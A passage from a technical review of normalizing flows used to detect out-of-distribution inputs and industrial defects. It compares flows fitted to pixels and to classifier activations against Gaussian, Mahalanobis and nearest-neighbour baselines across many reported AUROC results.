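These results support the proposed mechanism, but they also show that a flow on pixels is hard to repair. The flows had enough capacity to tell datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to give CIFAR-10 high densities and CelebA low ones, it separated the two sets clearly. But this training did not protect against another kind of anomaly, since the flow gave images of house numbers, which were not part of the training, about the same densities as CIFAR-10.

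### The same flow on features

Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a Real NVP on activations instead of pixels. They passed each picture through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded 1,792 activations per picture. The table compares this model's AUROC, in percent, with that of a Real NVP trained on pixels.

| Training data | Anomalies | Pixels | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
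| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

An AUROC of 6% means that the flow ranked about 94% of pairs the wrong way round. On activations, every result is above 50%, and all but one are nearly perfect. The smaller size of the activation vectors is unlikely to explain the difference, since they have 1,792 numbers, more than half of the 3,072 in an image.

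The exception is the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, which scored 73.3%. A flow trained on house numbers separated the same two sets of activations almost perfectly (last row), so the sets hardly overlap and EfficientNet had preserved the difference between them. The CIFAR-10 flow failed because it gave too high a density to a region that its training data did not occupy. This is a milder form of the problem with pixels, so switching to activations does not rule it out.

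*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar contrast for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. With CIFAR pictures as the normal data and CelebA portraits as the anomalies, diffusion models fitted to the activations of pretrained networks reached an AUROC of 100%, while four diffusion methods that used pixels scored between 65% and 90%. But nearest-neighbour distances computed from two of the pretrained networks also reached 100%, so the improvement comes more from using activations than from the density model.

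### What tabular data suggest

Like the entries in a row of a table, activations have no spatial order, so a flow has no neighbouring pixels to exploit. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested whether flows fail in the same way on tables. They trained NICE on half of the normal rows in each of 47 data sets, scored the remaining rows, and compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

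A low AUROC may only mean that the anomalies are hard to detect, so Kim and colleagues count a result as paradoxical only if most rival detectors beat the flow and every one that does wins by a large margin. No data set met this definition. The definition is lenient, though, because a single rival that barely beats the flow rules the paradox out. The raw results are more convincing. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8% against 83.6% for the runner-up, and it fell below 50% on only one data set, where eight of the 13 rivals did too. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same data sets, so all the averages are probably somewhat optimistic.

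Their first explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions than images, usually below 100. They prove that if normal data are varied enough compared with the anomalies, the anomalies can have a higher average log density, by a margin that grows as dimensions are added. To test this, they reduced images to fewer, statistically independent components and trained a Real NVP on those. For CelebA against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 12% with 1,024 components to 47% with 30. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose from 23% to 31%. All of these results are worse than chance.

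The second explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than pixels. Kim and colleagues measured this by estimating each data set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary independently, and dividing it by the number of entries in each example. The ratio was 0.4% for CIFAR-10 pixels and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. A low ratio means that many entries can be predicted from the others, which a coupling layer exploits.

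This explanation applies only partly to activations. For vectors of 512 activations that a neural network computed from images, Kim and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN, or 4.5% and 3.5% of the entries. They attribute the flow's success on such data to these percentages being higher than for pixels, but 4.5% is still much closer to the figure for pixels than to those for tables. The flow beat six other deep detectors on nine of ten data sets of image and text activations, but its AUROC ranged from 95% on CIFAR-10 to 58% on SVHN and 50% on film reviews.

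The experiment with reduced pictures also suggests that removing the pixel grid is not enough. The components have no spatial arrangement, and the flow used fully connected networks, not image-specific ones, but it still ranked house numbers above CIFAR-10. What the entries describe seems to matter more. Components computed from pixels still describe colours and contrast, and in those terms house numbers are just plainer pictures. A classifier's activations describe features that help tell its classes apart, so unfamiliar pictures are more likely to produce activations unlike those of the training data.

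A synthetic experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that flows may detect out-of-distribution inputs less reliably when activations are very wide. They trained NICE on 10,000 points from one Gaussian distribution and tested it on points from another with a different mean. Even with the means far apart, detection deteriorated sharply between 1,000 and 5,000 dimensions, a range that includes the activation widths of ResNet-50 (2,048) and Llama 3.1 8B (4,096). The cause is unclear. The effect disappeared when they changed the nonlinear function inside the flow's networks, and they did not observe it on real data.

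### When the backbone discards the difference

If the backbone gives two inputs the same activation, no flow fitted to the activations can separate them. In the work of Li and colleagues, the backbone gave cats and dogs nearly the same activations. This problem is called feature collapse, a term that later papers credit to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020).

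Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate feature collapse with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained a network to tell the clusters apart, and it squeezed the plane almost onto a line. A point far from both clusters was mapped onto one of them. This does not harm classification, because position along the line is enough to choose a class, but a detector can no longer identify the point as unusual.

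Their remedy is to make the backbone approximately preserve distances. Formally, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the backbone *f* should satisfy

$$K_L\, d(x,x') \le d(f(x),f(x')) \le K_U\, d(x,x'),$$

where *d* is a distance and *K*<sub>L</sub> and *K*<sub>U</sub> are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate this with two ingredients. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so that information about the input survives, and spectral normalisation limits how far a layer's weights can stretch any vector.

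They tested the constraint on telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, using detectors whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training activations. One detector had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it, and another improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint because the unconstrained backbone was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a wide ResNet. The guarantee also cannot hold for every input. Their backbone turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 numbers, and any continuous map to fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same output.

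Preserving more information about the input does not always improve detection. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, and forcing it to retain colour made detection worse in a test with coloured digits.

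Collapse is especially likely when all the training pictures are of one kind, such as microscope images of tissue. A classifier can tell tissue types apart without detecting that a picture shows tissue, so nothing in its training favours keeping the features that distinguish tissue from, say, a street scene. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that such a classifier would discard these features completely if training compressed its activations as far as possible. Real training does not go that far, but their experiments show a clear loss. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without labels, on ten specialised data sets. The AUROC values below, in percent, come from nearest-neighbour distances in each set of activations.

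| Activations | Unseen classes of the same kind | Pictures of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 75.8 | 91.0 |

Fine-tuning made it easier to detect new types of tissue but harder to detect pictures that aren't of tissue. Using both an original and a fine-tuned network avoids much of this trade-off. Yang and colleagues first rejected non-tissue pictures with the original DINOv2, then applied a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to the rest. This method scored 75.8% on new types of tissue and 99.2% on non-tissue pictures.

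The information is not always lost completely. In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions a ResNet-50's activations effectively used. On six of eight specialised data sets, this number was close to the number of classes, although each activation had 2,048 entries. In 38 of 40 trained models, the activations of unfamiliar pictures still extended further into the remaining directions than those of normal pictures. The researchers increased this difference by also training the backbone to reproduce the part of DINOv2's activations that does not distinguish the classes. On foreign pictures, this lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection by about 13 percentage points on average, without reducing classification accuracy.

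That remedy requires retraining the backbone. With a fixed backbone, a flow might still recover some of the signal, because it is very sensitive to directions in which normal activations hardly vary. This requires that the preprocessing has not removed those directions.

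## How well do flows on a classifier's activations detect unfamiliar images?

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows detect unfamiliar images much better from activations than from pixels. The choice of detector also depends on whether a flow works better than simpler models of the same activations. The Mahalanobis distance is the natural comparison, because a flow with only linear layers ranks images in exactly the same order.

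### A linear flow is a Gaussian fit

A linear flow relates an activation to its latent by *h* = *Az* + *b*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* a vector. If *z* follows a standard Gaussian, *h* follows a Gaussian with mean *b* and covariance *C* = *AA*<sup>⊤</sup>. Every Gaussian with an invertible covariance has this form, so training a linear flow fits the best such Gaussian to the training activations. Zisselman and Tamar prove that this Gaussian has the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of those activations.

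To see why, write the average log density of the training activations as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[d\log 2\pi + \log\det C + \mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}\Sigma) + (\mu-b)^\top C^{-1}(\mu-b)\right].$$

The last term is zero if *b* = *μ* and positive otherwise, so the best *b* is the mean. For the other terms, let *λ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *λ*<sub>d</sub> be the eigenvalues of *C*<sup>−1</sup>Σ, which are all positive. The trace is their sum, and log det *C* is log det Σ minus the sum of their logarithms. Training therefore minimises the sum of *λ*<sub>i</sub> − log *λ*<sub>i</sub>. Each difference is smallest at *λ*<sub>i</sub> = 1, and the eigenvalues all equal 1 only if *C* = Σ.

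The trained flow therefore whitens the activations, apart from a possible rotation or reflection of the latents, which leaves their lengths unchanged. It ranks activations exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, so any improvement over that distance has to come from the nonlinear layers.

### Starting from the Gaussian

Zisselman and Tamar's flow is a whitening step followed by coupling layers. The coupling layers start as the identity, so the flow begins training as a working Gaussian model. Their full detector has a separate flow for each class at the end of every block of the backbone. The flows at a given layer share one whitening step, which stays fixed while the coupling layers train. Each layer's score is the highest density among its flows, and the detector sums the layer scores using weights from a logistic regression.

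A backbone trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 needs 100 flows per layer, one for each class, and each is fitted to only a few hundred pictures. Giving each class its own Gaussian covariance often made detection worse, because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from so few pictures. The flows avoided this problem by starting from the covariance shared by all classes and learning only the deviations from it.

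The full method also changes every pixel of the image by a small step ε in the direction that raises the activation's density, then runs the backbone again and scores the new activation. This should raise the density more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which would widen the gap between them. Lee and colleagues had used the same technique with the Mahalanobis distance.

The step size and layer weights need tuning on both normal and abnormal inputs. Zisselman and Tamar tuned them once with 1,000 unfamiliar pictures and once with adversarial examples, which are normal pictures altered slightly to make the classifier err. Tuning with adversarial examples needs no out-of-distribution data. The table gives AUROC values, in percent, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet pictures, and LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

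| Anomalies | Tuned on | Mahalanobis, perturbed | Flow, unperturbed | Flow, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | adversarial examples | 66.2 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| TinyImageNet | adversarial examples | 76.9 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| SVHN | adversarial examples | 93.2 | 90.7 | 95.1 |
| LSUN | unfamiliar pictures | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| TinyImageNet | unfamiliar pictures | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| SVHN | unfamiliar pictures | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.5 |

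When no unfamiliar images were used for tuning, the flow raised the AUROC by 21 points on LSUN and 13 on TinyImageNet. Most of this improvement came from the flow, since the perturbation added only 5.2 and 3.3 points. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation lowered the flow's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 91.4% to 87.9%.

Tuning data mattered more than the density model. With 1,000 unfamiliar pictures to tune on, the Mahalanobis distance gained 32 points on LSUN, and the flow's lead shrank to less than one point. The layer weights probably explain this. On TinyImageNet, a Gaussian fitted to the first layer alone reached 97.0%, so the 76.9% in the table probably means that tuning on adversarial examples put the weight on the wrong layers. The first layer's high score also suggests that these test pictures differ from CIFAR-100 in low-level appearance, such as traces of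 resizing, as well as in subject.

Where the Gaussian scored above 98%, the flow added at most 1.2 points, but gains this small can still matter in practice. For LSUN, with tuning on unfamiliar pictures and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, the Gaussian missed 9.1% of the anomalies and the perturbed flow missed 3.8%.

The large gains are less certain than they look. In their supplement, Zisselman and Tamar test a second arrangement of the flow's layers and report different Mahalanobis results for the same backbone and kind of tuning: 82.3% on LSUN and 87.9% on TinyImageNet. The second flow improved on these baselines by only 4.2 and 1.7 points, although it gained 8.0 on house numbers. A flow probably improves on the Gaussian here, but the size of the improvement depends on which Gaussian results are used as the baseline.

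### One flow, no labels

Cook and colleagues simplified the method. They fitted a single Glow flow with ten blocks to the penultimate activations, without using class labels or perturbing the images, and trained it for one pass through the data. Before fitting, they scaled every activation vector to length 1. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of their flow, the maximum softmax probability and ReAct on two classifiers trained on ImageNet. SUN and Places are datasets of scenes.

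| Backbone | Anomalies | Softmax | ReAct | Flow, raw activations | Flow, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 80.5 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 88.4 | 96.4 | 49.8 | 81.8 |
| ResNet-50 | SUN | 81.6 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Places | 80.5 | 91.9 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Swin-T | Textures | 81.7 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| Swin-T | iNaturalist | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
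| Swin-T | SUN | 81.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Swin-T | Places | 80.3 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 77.0 |

On the ResNet-50, the flow detected textures better than the other methods did, by nearly eight points, but it was the worst at detecting the other kinds of unfamiliar image, behind even the 2016 softmax baseline. Close-ups of fabric or bark look unlike ImageNet photographs, whereas nature photographs and scenes resemble them and differ mainly in subject. The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern, with the flow leading on random noise (99.4%) and house numbers (96.1%) but scoring 85.9% on CIFAR-100, below the energy score's 88.4%.

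Cook and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all existing ones on far-OOD data. Their comparison doesn't support that claim, because it omits the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, the two competing methods that use the same activations. It therefore can't show whether the flow's nonlinear layers made it better at detecting textures than a Gaussian on the same activations.

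### Why unit length helps

Scaling activations to unit length raised the ResNet-50's AUROC on textures from 86.95% to 98.20%, and by between 13 and 32 points on the other sets. Cook and colleagues explain this by how the classifier computes its logits. Apart from a constant, each logit is the activation's length multiplied by how well its direction matches that class's weights. The direction therefore indicates what the picture shows, and the length mostly indicates the classifier's confidence. A clear picture of a cat may have an unusually long activation, and a flow fitted to raw activations would then give it a low density.

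Müller and Hein had traced the failures of Gaussian models to the same cause, and they confirmed it by artificially changing the lengths of an ImageNet Transformer's activations for unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved when they lengthened the activations and got worse when they shortened them. Pictures of a single colour often went undetected because the network responds to them only weakly, which makes their activations short.

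Scaling also halved the mismatch between the spread of individual classes and the shared covariance in that Transformer, but made no difference in another whose activation lengths already fitted the Gaussian model. A similar difference between backbones may explain why scaling helped Cook and colleagues' ResNet-50 much more than their Swin-T. Because scaling also helps Gaussian models, the large improvement on textures is evidence for the preprocessing rather than for flows.

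Scaling activations to unit length may not be the best choice. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each activation by its length raised to a power *β*, so that *β* = 0 leaves it unchanged and *β* = 1 gives it unit length. For Mahalanobis detectors, choosing *β* using only in-distribution data typically worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

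An adjustable *β* might help flows even more. Activations of length 1 all lie on a sphere, and a flow can raise the density of data on a surface without limit. Gaussians with a little added variance don't have this problem. With *β* at 0.9, for example, the lengths would still vary a little and the flow's density would stay finite.

### Does more training help or hurt?

In Cook and colleagues' experiments, longer training made the detector worse. Their CIFAR-10 flow separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 96.1% after one epoch and 84.4% after 1,000. Over that time, the densities of both the training pictures and the house numbers rose, while the densities of new CIFAR-10 pictures fell behind those of the training pictures.

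Some of this is ordinary overfitting, which one can detect with held-out normal pictures. But the AUROC peaked long before the held-out loss began to rise, so stopping when that loss was lowest would have been too late. Better density models didn't consistently help either. Against house numbers, Real NVP scored 92.1%, Glow 97.0% and the more accurate residual flow of Chen and colleagues 96.9%. Against CIFAR-100, they scored 86.3%, 85.9% and 80.3% respectively.

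Zisselman and Tamar observed the opposite. The AUROC of their flow started at the Gaussian's level and rose steadily with training, from 97.0% to 98.4% on the first layer of a ResNet with TinyImageNet as the anomalies. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The starting point.** Their flow starts as a good detector, while a Glow flow has to find the shape of the data first. However, Zisselman and Tamar also trained an ordinary nonlinear flow from scratch, and its AUROC rose too, erratically, until it matched the Gaussian. The starting point therefore explains the steadiness of the rise better than its direction.
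- **The stopping rule.** They stopped when the likelihood of held-out pictures ceased to rise, so their curves don't cover the hundreds of epochs of overfitting that Cook and colleagues allowed. This cannot explain why Cook and colleagues saw a decline before overfitting set in.
- **The layer.** A classifier fits its training pictures closely, so their penultimate activations can differ from those of new pictures of the same classes. A flow that learns these peculiarities becomes less useful for new pictures. The first layer responds to edges and colours and should treat training pictures and new ones much the same.
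- **The scaling.** Only Cook and colleagues put the activations on a sphere. Unfamiliar activations lie on it as well, so when a flow raises the density near the sphere, it raises theirs too. That would fit the rising density of house numbers.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a continuous flow to the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18, which they standardised but did not scale to unit length. The full densities of normal and unfamiliar pictures overlapped after 59 epochs and separated only after about 2,000. Long training on the penultimate layer is therefore not always harmful, which counts against the layer being the whole explanation. But a continuous flow learns differently from Glow, which may also explain the different result.

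In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) scaled activations to unit length and still got a better result with 100 epochs (93.8%) than with 10 (88.4%). This may not rule out the scaling as the main cause of worse detection after longer training, because they kept the version of the flow that best separated normal scans from a validation set of breast ultrasound images. A longer run gave them more versions to choose from, and any decline after the peak would not appear in the result.

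Nobody has yet varied the layer, the scaling and the training time separately in one experiment, so the cause remains open. Normal data alone don't show a user when to stop training. Cook and colleagues' rule of training for one epoch avoids this choice, but they found the early peak on images of house numbers, which are also one of their test sets. The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the dataset. One pass through ImageNet covers about 25 times as many images as one pass through CIFAR-10.

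### How much depends on the backbone

Cook and colleagues also fitted flows to the activations of 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and tested each flow on textures. AUROC correlated with two properties of the activations. One was tolerance (*r* = 0.72), the average cosine similarity between unit-length activations of the same class, which is high when classes form tight clusters. The other was uniformity (*r* = −0.68), which measures how evenly the activations spread over the unit sphere. A flow thus works best when normal activations form compact clusters and leave most of the sphere empty, because unfamiliar activations are then more likely to land in the gaps.

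A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to these properties. Tolerance was uncorrelated with accuracy (*r* = −0.02), and more accurate classifiers tended to spread their activations more evenly (*r* = 0.50), which makes the flow perform worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that accuracy is also a poor guide to how well other detectors work. It compares 56 ResNet-50s and four vision Transformers, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, using 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images. The Transformers classified images more accurately than the ResNets but were no better at detection.

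*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, a training penalty that pulls each activation towards the mean of its class, hurt detection. This is compatible with Cook and colleagues' finding that tighter clusters went with better detection, because they compared classifiers that happened to differ in how tightly they cluster, and tested them only on textures. Training a classifier to tighten its clusters can also pull unfamiliar images into them, which is the feature collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues described.

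Properties other than tight clustering also matter. Janiak and colleagues found that two measurements on normal data tracked the performance of Mahalanobis detectors across many pretrained backbones: how the variance within classes is distributed over directions, and the local intrinsic dimension. Such measurements could let a user reject an unsuitable backbone before collecting any anomalies, but whether they also predict how well a flow will perform is untested.

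### Flows against current detectors

The strongest recent result for flows comes from medical imaging. Lotfi and colleagues fitted a small Real NVP, with four coupling layers, to activations from all five stages of a ResNet-18 that classifies CT slices by organ. The flow reached an AUROC of 93.8%. ViM, the best of ten other methods, reached 88.1%. It combines the logits with how far an activation lies from the main directions of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance reached 64.7%.

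In a second test, with three-dimensional brain scans, the flow scored 84.6% on average and the Mahalanobis distance 80.9%. Scores varied widely between kinds of anomaly. When the normal scans showed tumours, the flow detected every scan of the abdomen or spine, but scored 62.7% on healthy brains and 59.0% on the brains of stroke patients.

Part of the flow's lead may come from the activations it uses, since most rival methods use only those from the end of the network. Lotfi and colleagues found that their flow did worse on average with fewer stages. The flow also had the advantage of a validation set of other anomalies. A fair test would compare it with a Gaussian fitted to activations from the same five stages, scaled to unit length.

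Flows have done less well on standard photographs. Järve and colleagues noted that Cook and colleagues had not compared their flow with the leading methods of the OpenOOD benchmark, and ran such a comparison with their own continuous flow, derived from a diffusion model trained on the activations. The diffusion model defines a differential equation that carries each activation to Gaussian noise, and adding up the change in volume along the path gives the density. The table shows AUROC values in percent. The simple Gaussian ignores correlations between entries, so it is weaker than the Mahalanobis distance.

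| Normal data | Anomalies | Flow, full density | Flow, prior density | Simple Gaussian | Best of six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.3 | 89.4 | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.7 | 92.5 | 75.4 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.2 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.4 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.2 | 59.1 | 70.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 63.8 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

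On CIFAR-10, the flow did almost as well as the best competing methods. On ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, it failed, and even the simple Gaussian did much better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or trained too briefly for 200 classes, which is plausible because they used the same design for every data set. The failure also illustrates the value of Zisselman and Tamar's approach, in which the flow starts as a Gaussian and so begins training with the Gaussian's performance. Fitting the flow for ImageNet-200 took about 19 hours on a graphics card, while fitting the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

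A better backbone can rescue a density model on ImageNet. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also computed densities with a diffusion model's differential equation, but used activations from three networks pretrained without labels. They compared the density with nearest neighbours and with the residual, which measures only how far an activation lies outside the main directions of the training data. These are the average AUROC values, in percent, over four sets of unfamiliar pictures:

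| Backbone | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Flow density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.6 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| DINO | 87.3 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 93.2 |

Changing the detector altered the result by at most three points, whereas changing the backbone altered it by up to 29. Against iNaturalist, all three detectors scored below 50% on MAE activations and above 99% on DINOv2 activations.

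*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) found that the choice of detector matters less as backbones grow. It compared a single Gaussian, fitted without labels, with a diffusion-based detector that measures the slope and curvature of the log density around each activation. On hard near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, the Gaussian averaged 70.7% and the diffusion detector 61.4% with the smallest of three DINOv3 backbones. With the largest, the averages were 88.7% and 88.2%.

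The results were similar for text. With activations from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, the two detectors were within half a point of each other on both test sets. This is only indirect evidence about flows, because the diffusion detector is not a flow. But it shows that a flexible model of the activations does not always beat a Gaussian when the backbone is good. A flow fitted to a language model's activations, described later, also only matched the Mahalanobis distance.

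Unfamiliar images remain hard to detect even with strong backbones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, which removes most of the differences in style that make other test sets easy. Of 21 detectors, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance performed best on six of eight backbones, in each case with the unit-length scaling of Müller and Hein. The margins over the runner-up were small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 2.8 for the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, every combination of backbone and detector still accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

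A new flow should therefore have to beat the unit-length Mahalanobis distance on photographs. None of the image experiments with flows described here includes that baseline. Until one does, there is little reason to prefer a flow for ordinary photographs, because it needs extra training and it is unclear when to stop training.

The backbone can limit detection even more severely outside images. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the physical properties of crystals. They held out groups of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and covered 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group. The average AUROC was 52.0% for a Real NVP flow, 51.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 53.1% for the best detector, which used cosine similarity.

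To find out whether the poor results came from the detectors or the activations, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled activations from both groups. Even these averaged only 54.3%, although they came close to 100% in a few combinations, where a better density model might help. In most of the others, the networks seem not to have retained the difference between the groups in a form that a simple classifier could use, perhaps because predicting the property didn't require it. Where the networks made larger errors on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones, the density and distance detectors did better as the gap grew.

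## How do flows find defects in images, and does the volume term help?

In industrial inspection, a detector searches pictures of manufactured items for small faults, such as a scratch on a metal nut or a crack in a tile. Factories have many pictures of faultless items but few of faulty ones, and nobody can list every possible fault in advance. A flow suits this task because it can train on pictures of faultless items alone. Published detectors differ in whether their scores include the volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches space at a point.

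### One score for each location

The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 pictures of 15 products. Ten are objects, such as cables and screws, and five are textures, such as carpet and wood. Each product has between 60 and 320 training pictures, all of faultless items. Researchers usually train a separate flow for each product, using the activations of a fixed backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

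A defect may cover only a small part of the image, so most of these detectors keep the whole grid of activations that a layer produces, with one vector for each region. The flow assigns a density to each vector. A typical detector does this at several layers, enlarges each grid of densities to the size of the image and adds the grids. Low totals show where the defect is.

Benchmarks report one AUROC for whole images and another for individual pixels. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) caution in *ResAD++* that the pixel AUROC can stay high even when a detector fails to locate small defects, because most pixels are normal.

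Four detectors have shaped this line of work:

- Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn (2020), in *Same Same But DifferNet*, average the activations over the whole picture at three picture sizes. This gives the flow 768 numbers and produces one score per picture. To find the defect, they trace the gradient of the score back to the pixels.
- Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka (2021), in *CFLOW-AD*, score each location separately. The flow also receives a code for the location, so it can learn that an activation is normal in one part of the picture and unusual in another.
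- Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FastFlow*, use convolutional networks inside the coupling layers. The flow processes the whole grid at once, and the scale and shift at one location can depend on its neighbours.
- *U-Flow* (2022) links coarse and fine grids in a U-shaped flow, which relates each location to its wider surroundings. It also sets the alarm threshold without examples of defects.

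On whole pictures from MVTec AD, DifferNet reached an AUROC of 94.9%, while nearest-neighbour distances on activations from the same backbone reached 83.9%. Part of this gap may arise because DifferNet averages scores over rotated copies of each picture. The gap is much smaller when flows are compared with stronger methods. CFLOW-AD reached 98.3%, compared with 97.9% for PaDiM, which computes a Mahalanobis distance at each location. With the same backbone, FastFlow reached 99.3% and PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour method, reached 99.1%.

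Speed is a clearer advantage. In that comparison, FastFlow added 34 milliseconds per picture to the backbone's running time and PatchCore added 159.

Some of the published accuracy also comes from tuning that a factory could not do without defective examples. Gudovskiy and colleagues report each product's result at the image resolution that scored best. For transistors, this raised the pixel AUROC from 80.5% at 512 × 512 pixels to 98.0% at 128 × 128. *U-Flow*, whose detector ranks second to FastFlow among flow-based detectors, attributes FastFlow's results to unfair tuning on the test set.

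### New products, wrong combinations and street scenes

A flow trained on cables is of little use for carpets, because even faultless carpets produce activations unlike those of cables. ResAD++ reduces this problem by comparing each new activation with activations from a few pictures of faultless items of the same product. It subtracts the closest match and passes the difference to the flow. For a normal item, the difference should be small whatever the product.

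Yao and colleagues trained on MVTec AD and tested on VisA, a benchmark of 12 other products, with four reference pictures of each product. The flow's image AUROC was 59.0% on the original activations and 84.9% on the differences. Further additions, including a network that makes the differences similar in size across products, raised it to 89.3%. PatchCore scored 82.6% with the same four pictures, but without the labelled defects from other products that ResAD++ had trained on. With a larger backbone, eight reference pictures and VisA as the training set, ResAD++ reached 98.6% on MVTec AD.

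ResAD++ did much worse on faults in which normal parts are wrongly combined, such as a bag with two long screws and no short one. Its best result on a benchmark of such faults was 70.8%. Each screw looks normal on its own, so a score for each location may contain little evidence of the fault.

*BUSSARD* (Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn, 2026) fits a flow to relations between objects instead of to image activations. One network converts a picture into a list of relations such as "plate on chair", and another turns the words into 900 numbers. A third network compresses these to 512, and a flow scores the result by its full density. The AUROC was 97.9% for dining rooms and 95.3% for offices. Without the compression, the AUROC for dining rooms fell to 85.4%, which suggests that the number of dimensions matters here too.

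These results are better evidence about the flow than about the complete system, because the first network often left the unusual relation out of its list and the researchers added it by hand. The flow's performance also depended on the rooms in its training data. When they trained it on a different collection of indoor pictures, it still scored 92.5% on dining rooms but only 60.0% on offices.

Flows can also monitor a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture. In *DAAIN*, von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021) did this for a network that labels roads, people and other parts of street scenes. The network computes too many activations for one flow to model, so they sampled up to 1,784 of them, at fixed positions spread evenly across its layers and the picture. They trained the flow on unaltered scenes.

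Altered pictures did not receive lower densities than ordinary ones, so the flow's density failed as a score. The volume term cannot explain this failure, because the flow used GIN coupling layers, which preserve volume. Its full density therefore ranks pictures in the same order as the length of their latents.

Von Baußnern and colleagues then tried other ways to score the latents. The best one fitted a histogram to each latent entry and added up how rare the values were. Its AUROC, averaged over eight kinds of alteration, was 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the length of the latent. Histograms have the advantage of not assuming that the latents follow the prior. The Mahalanobis distance of the latents doesn't assume this either but reached only 56.7%, perhaps because the training set, with fewer than 3,000 pictures, was too small to estimate such a large covariance matrix.

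The detector's success depended strongly on how the image was altered. With the best settings for each alteration, it recognised fog and upside-down pictures perfectly and frost with an AUROC of 85.0%. It was close to chance on three of the four adversarial attacks, with AUROCs between 51.7% and 57.4%. One of those three attacks seriously disrupted the segmentation, so the detector missed at least one harmful change.

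### When latent length and full density disagree

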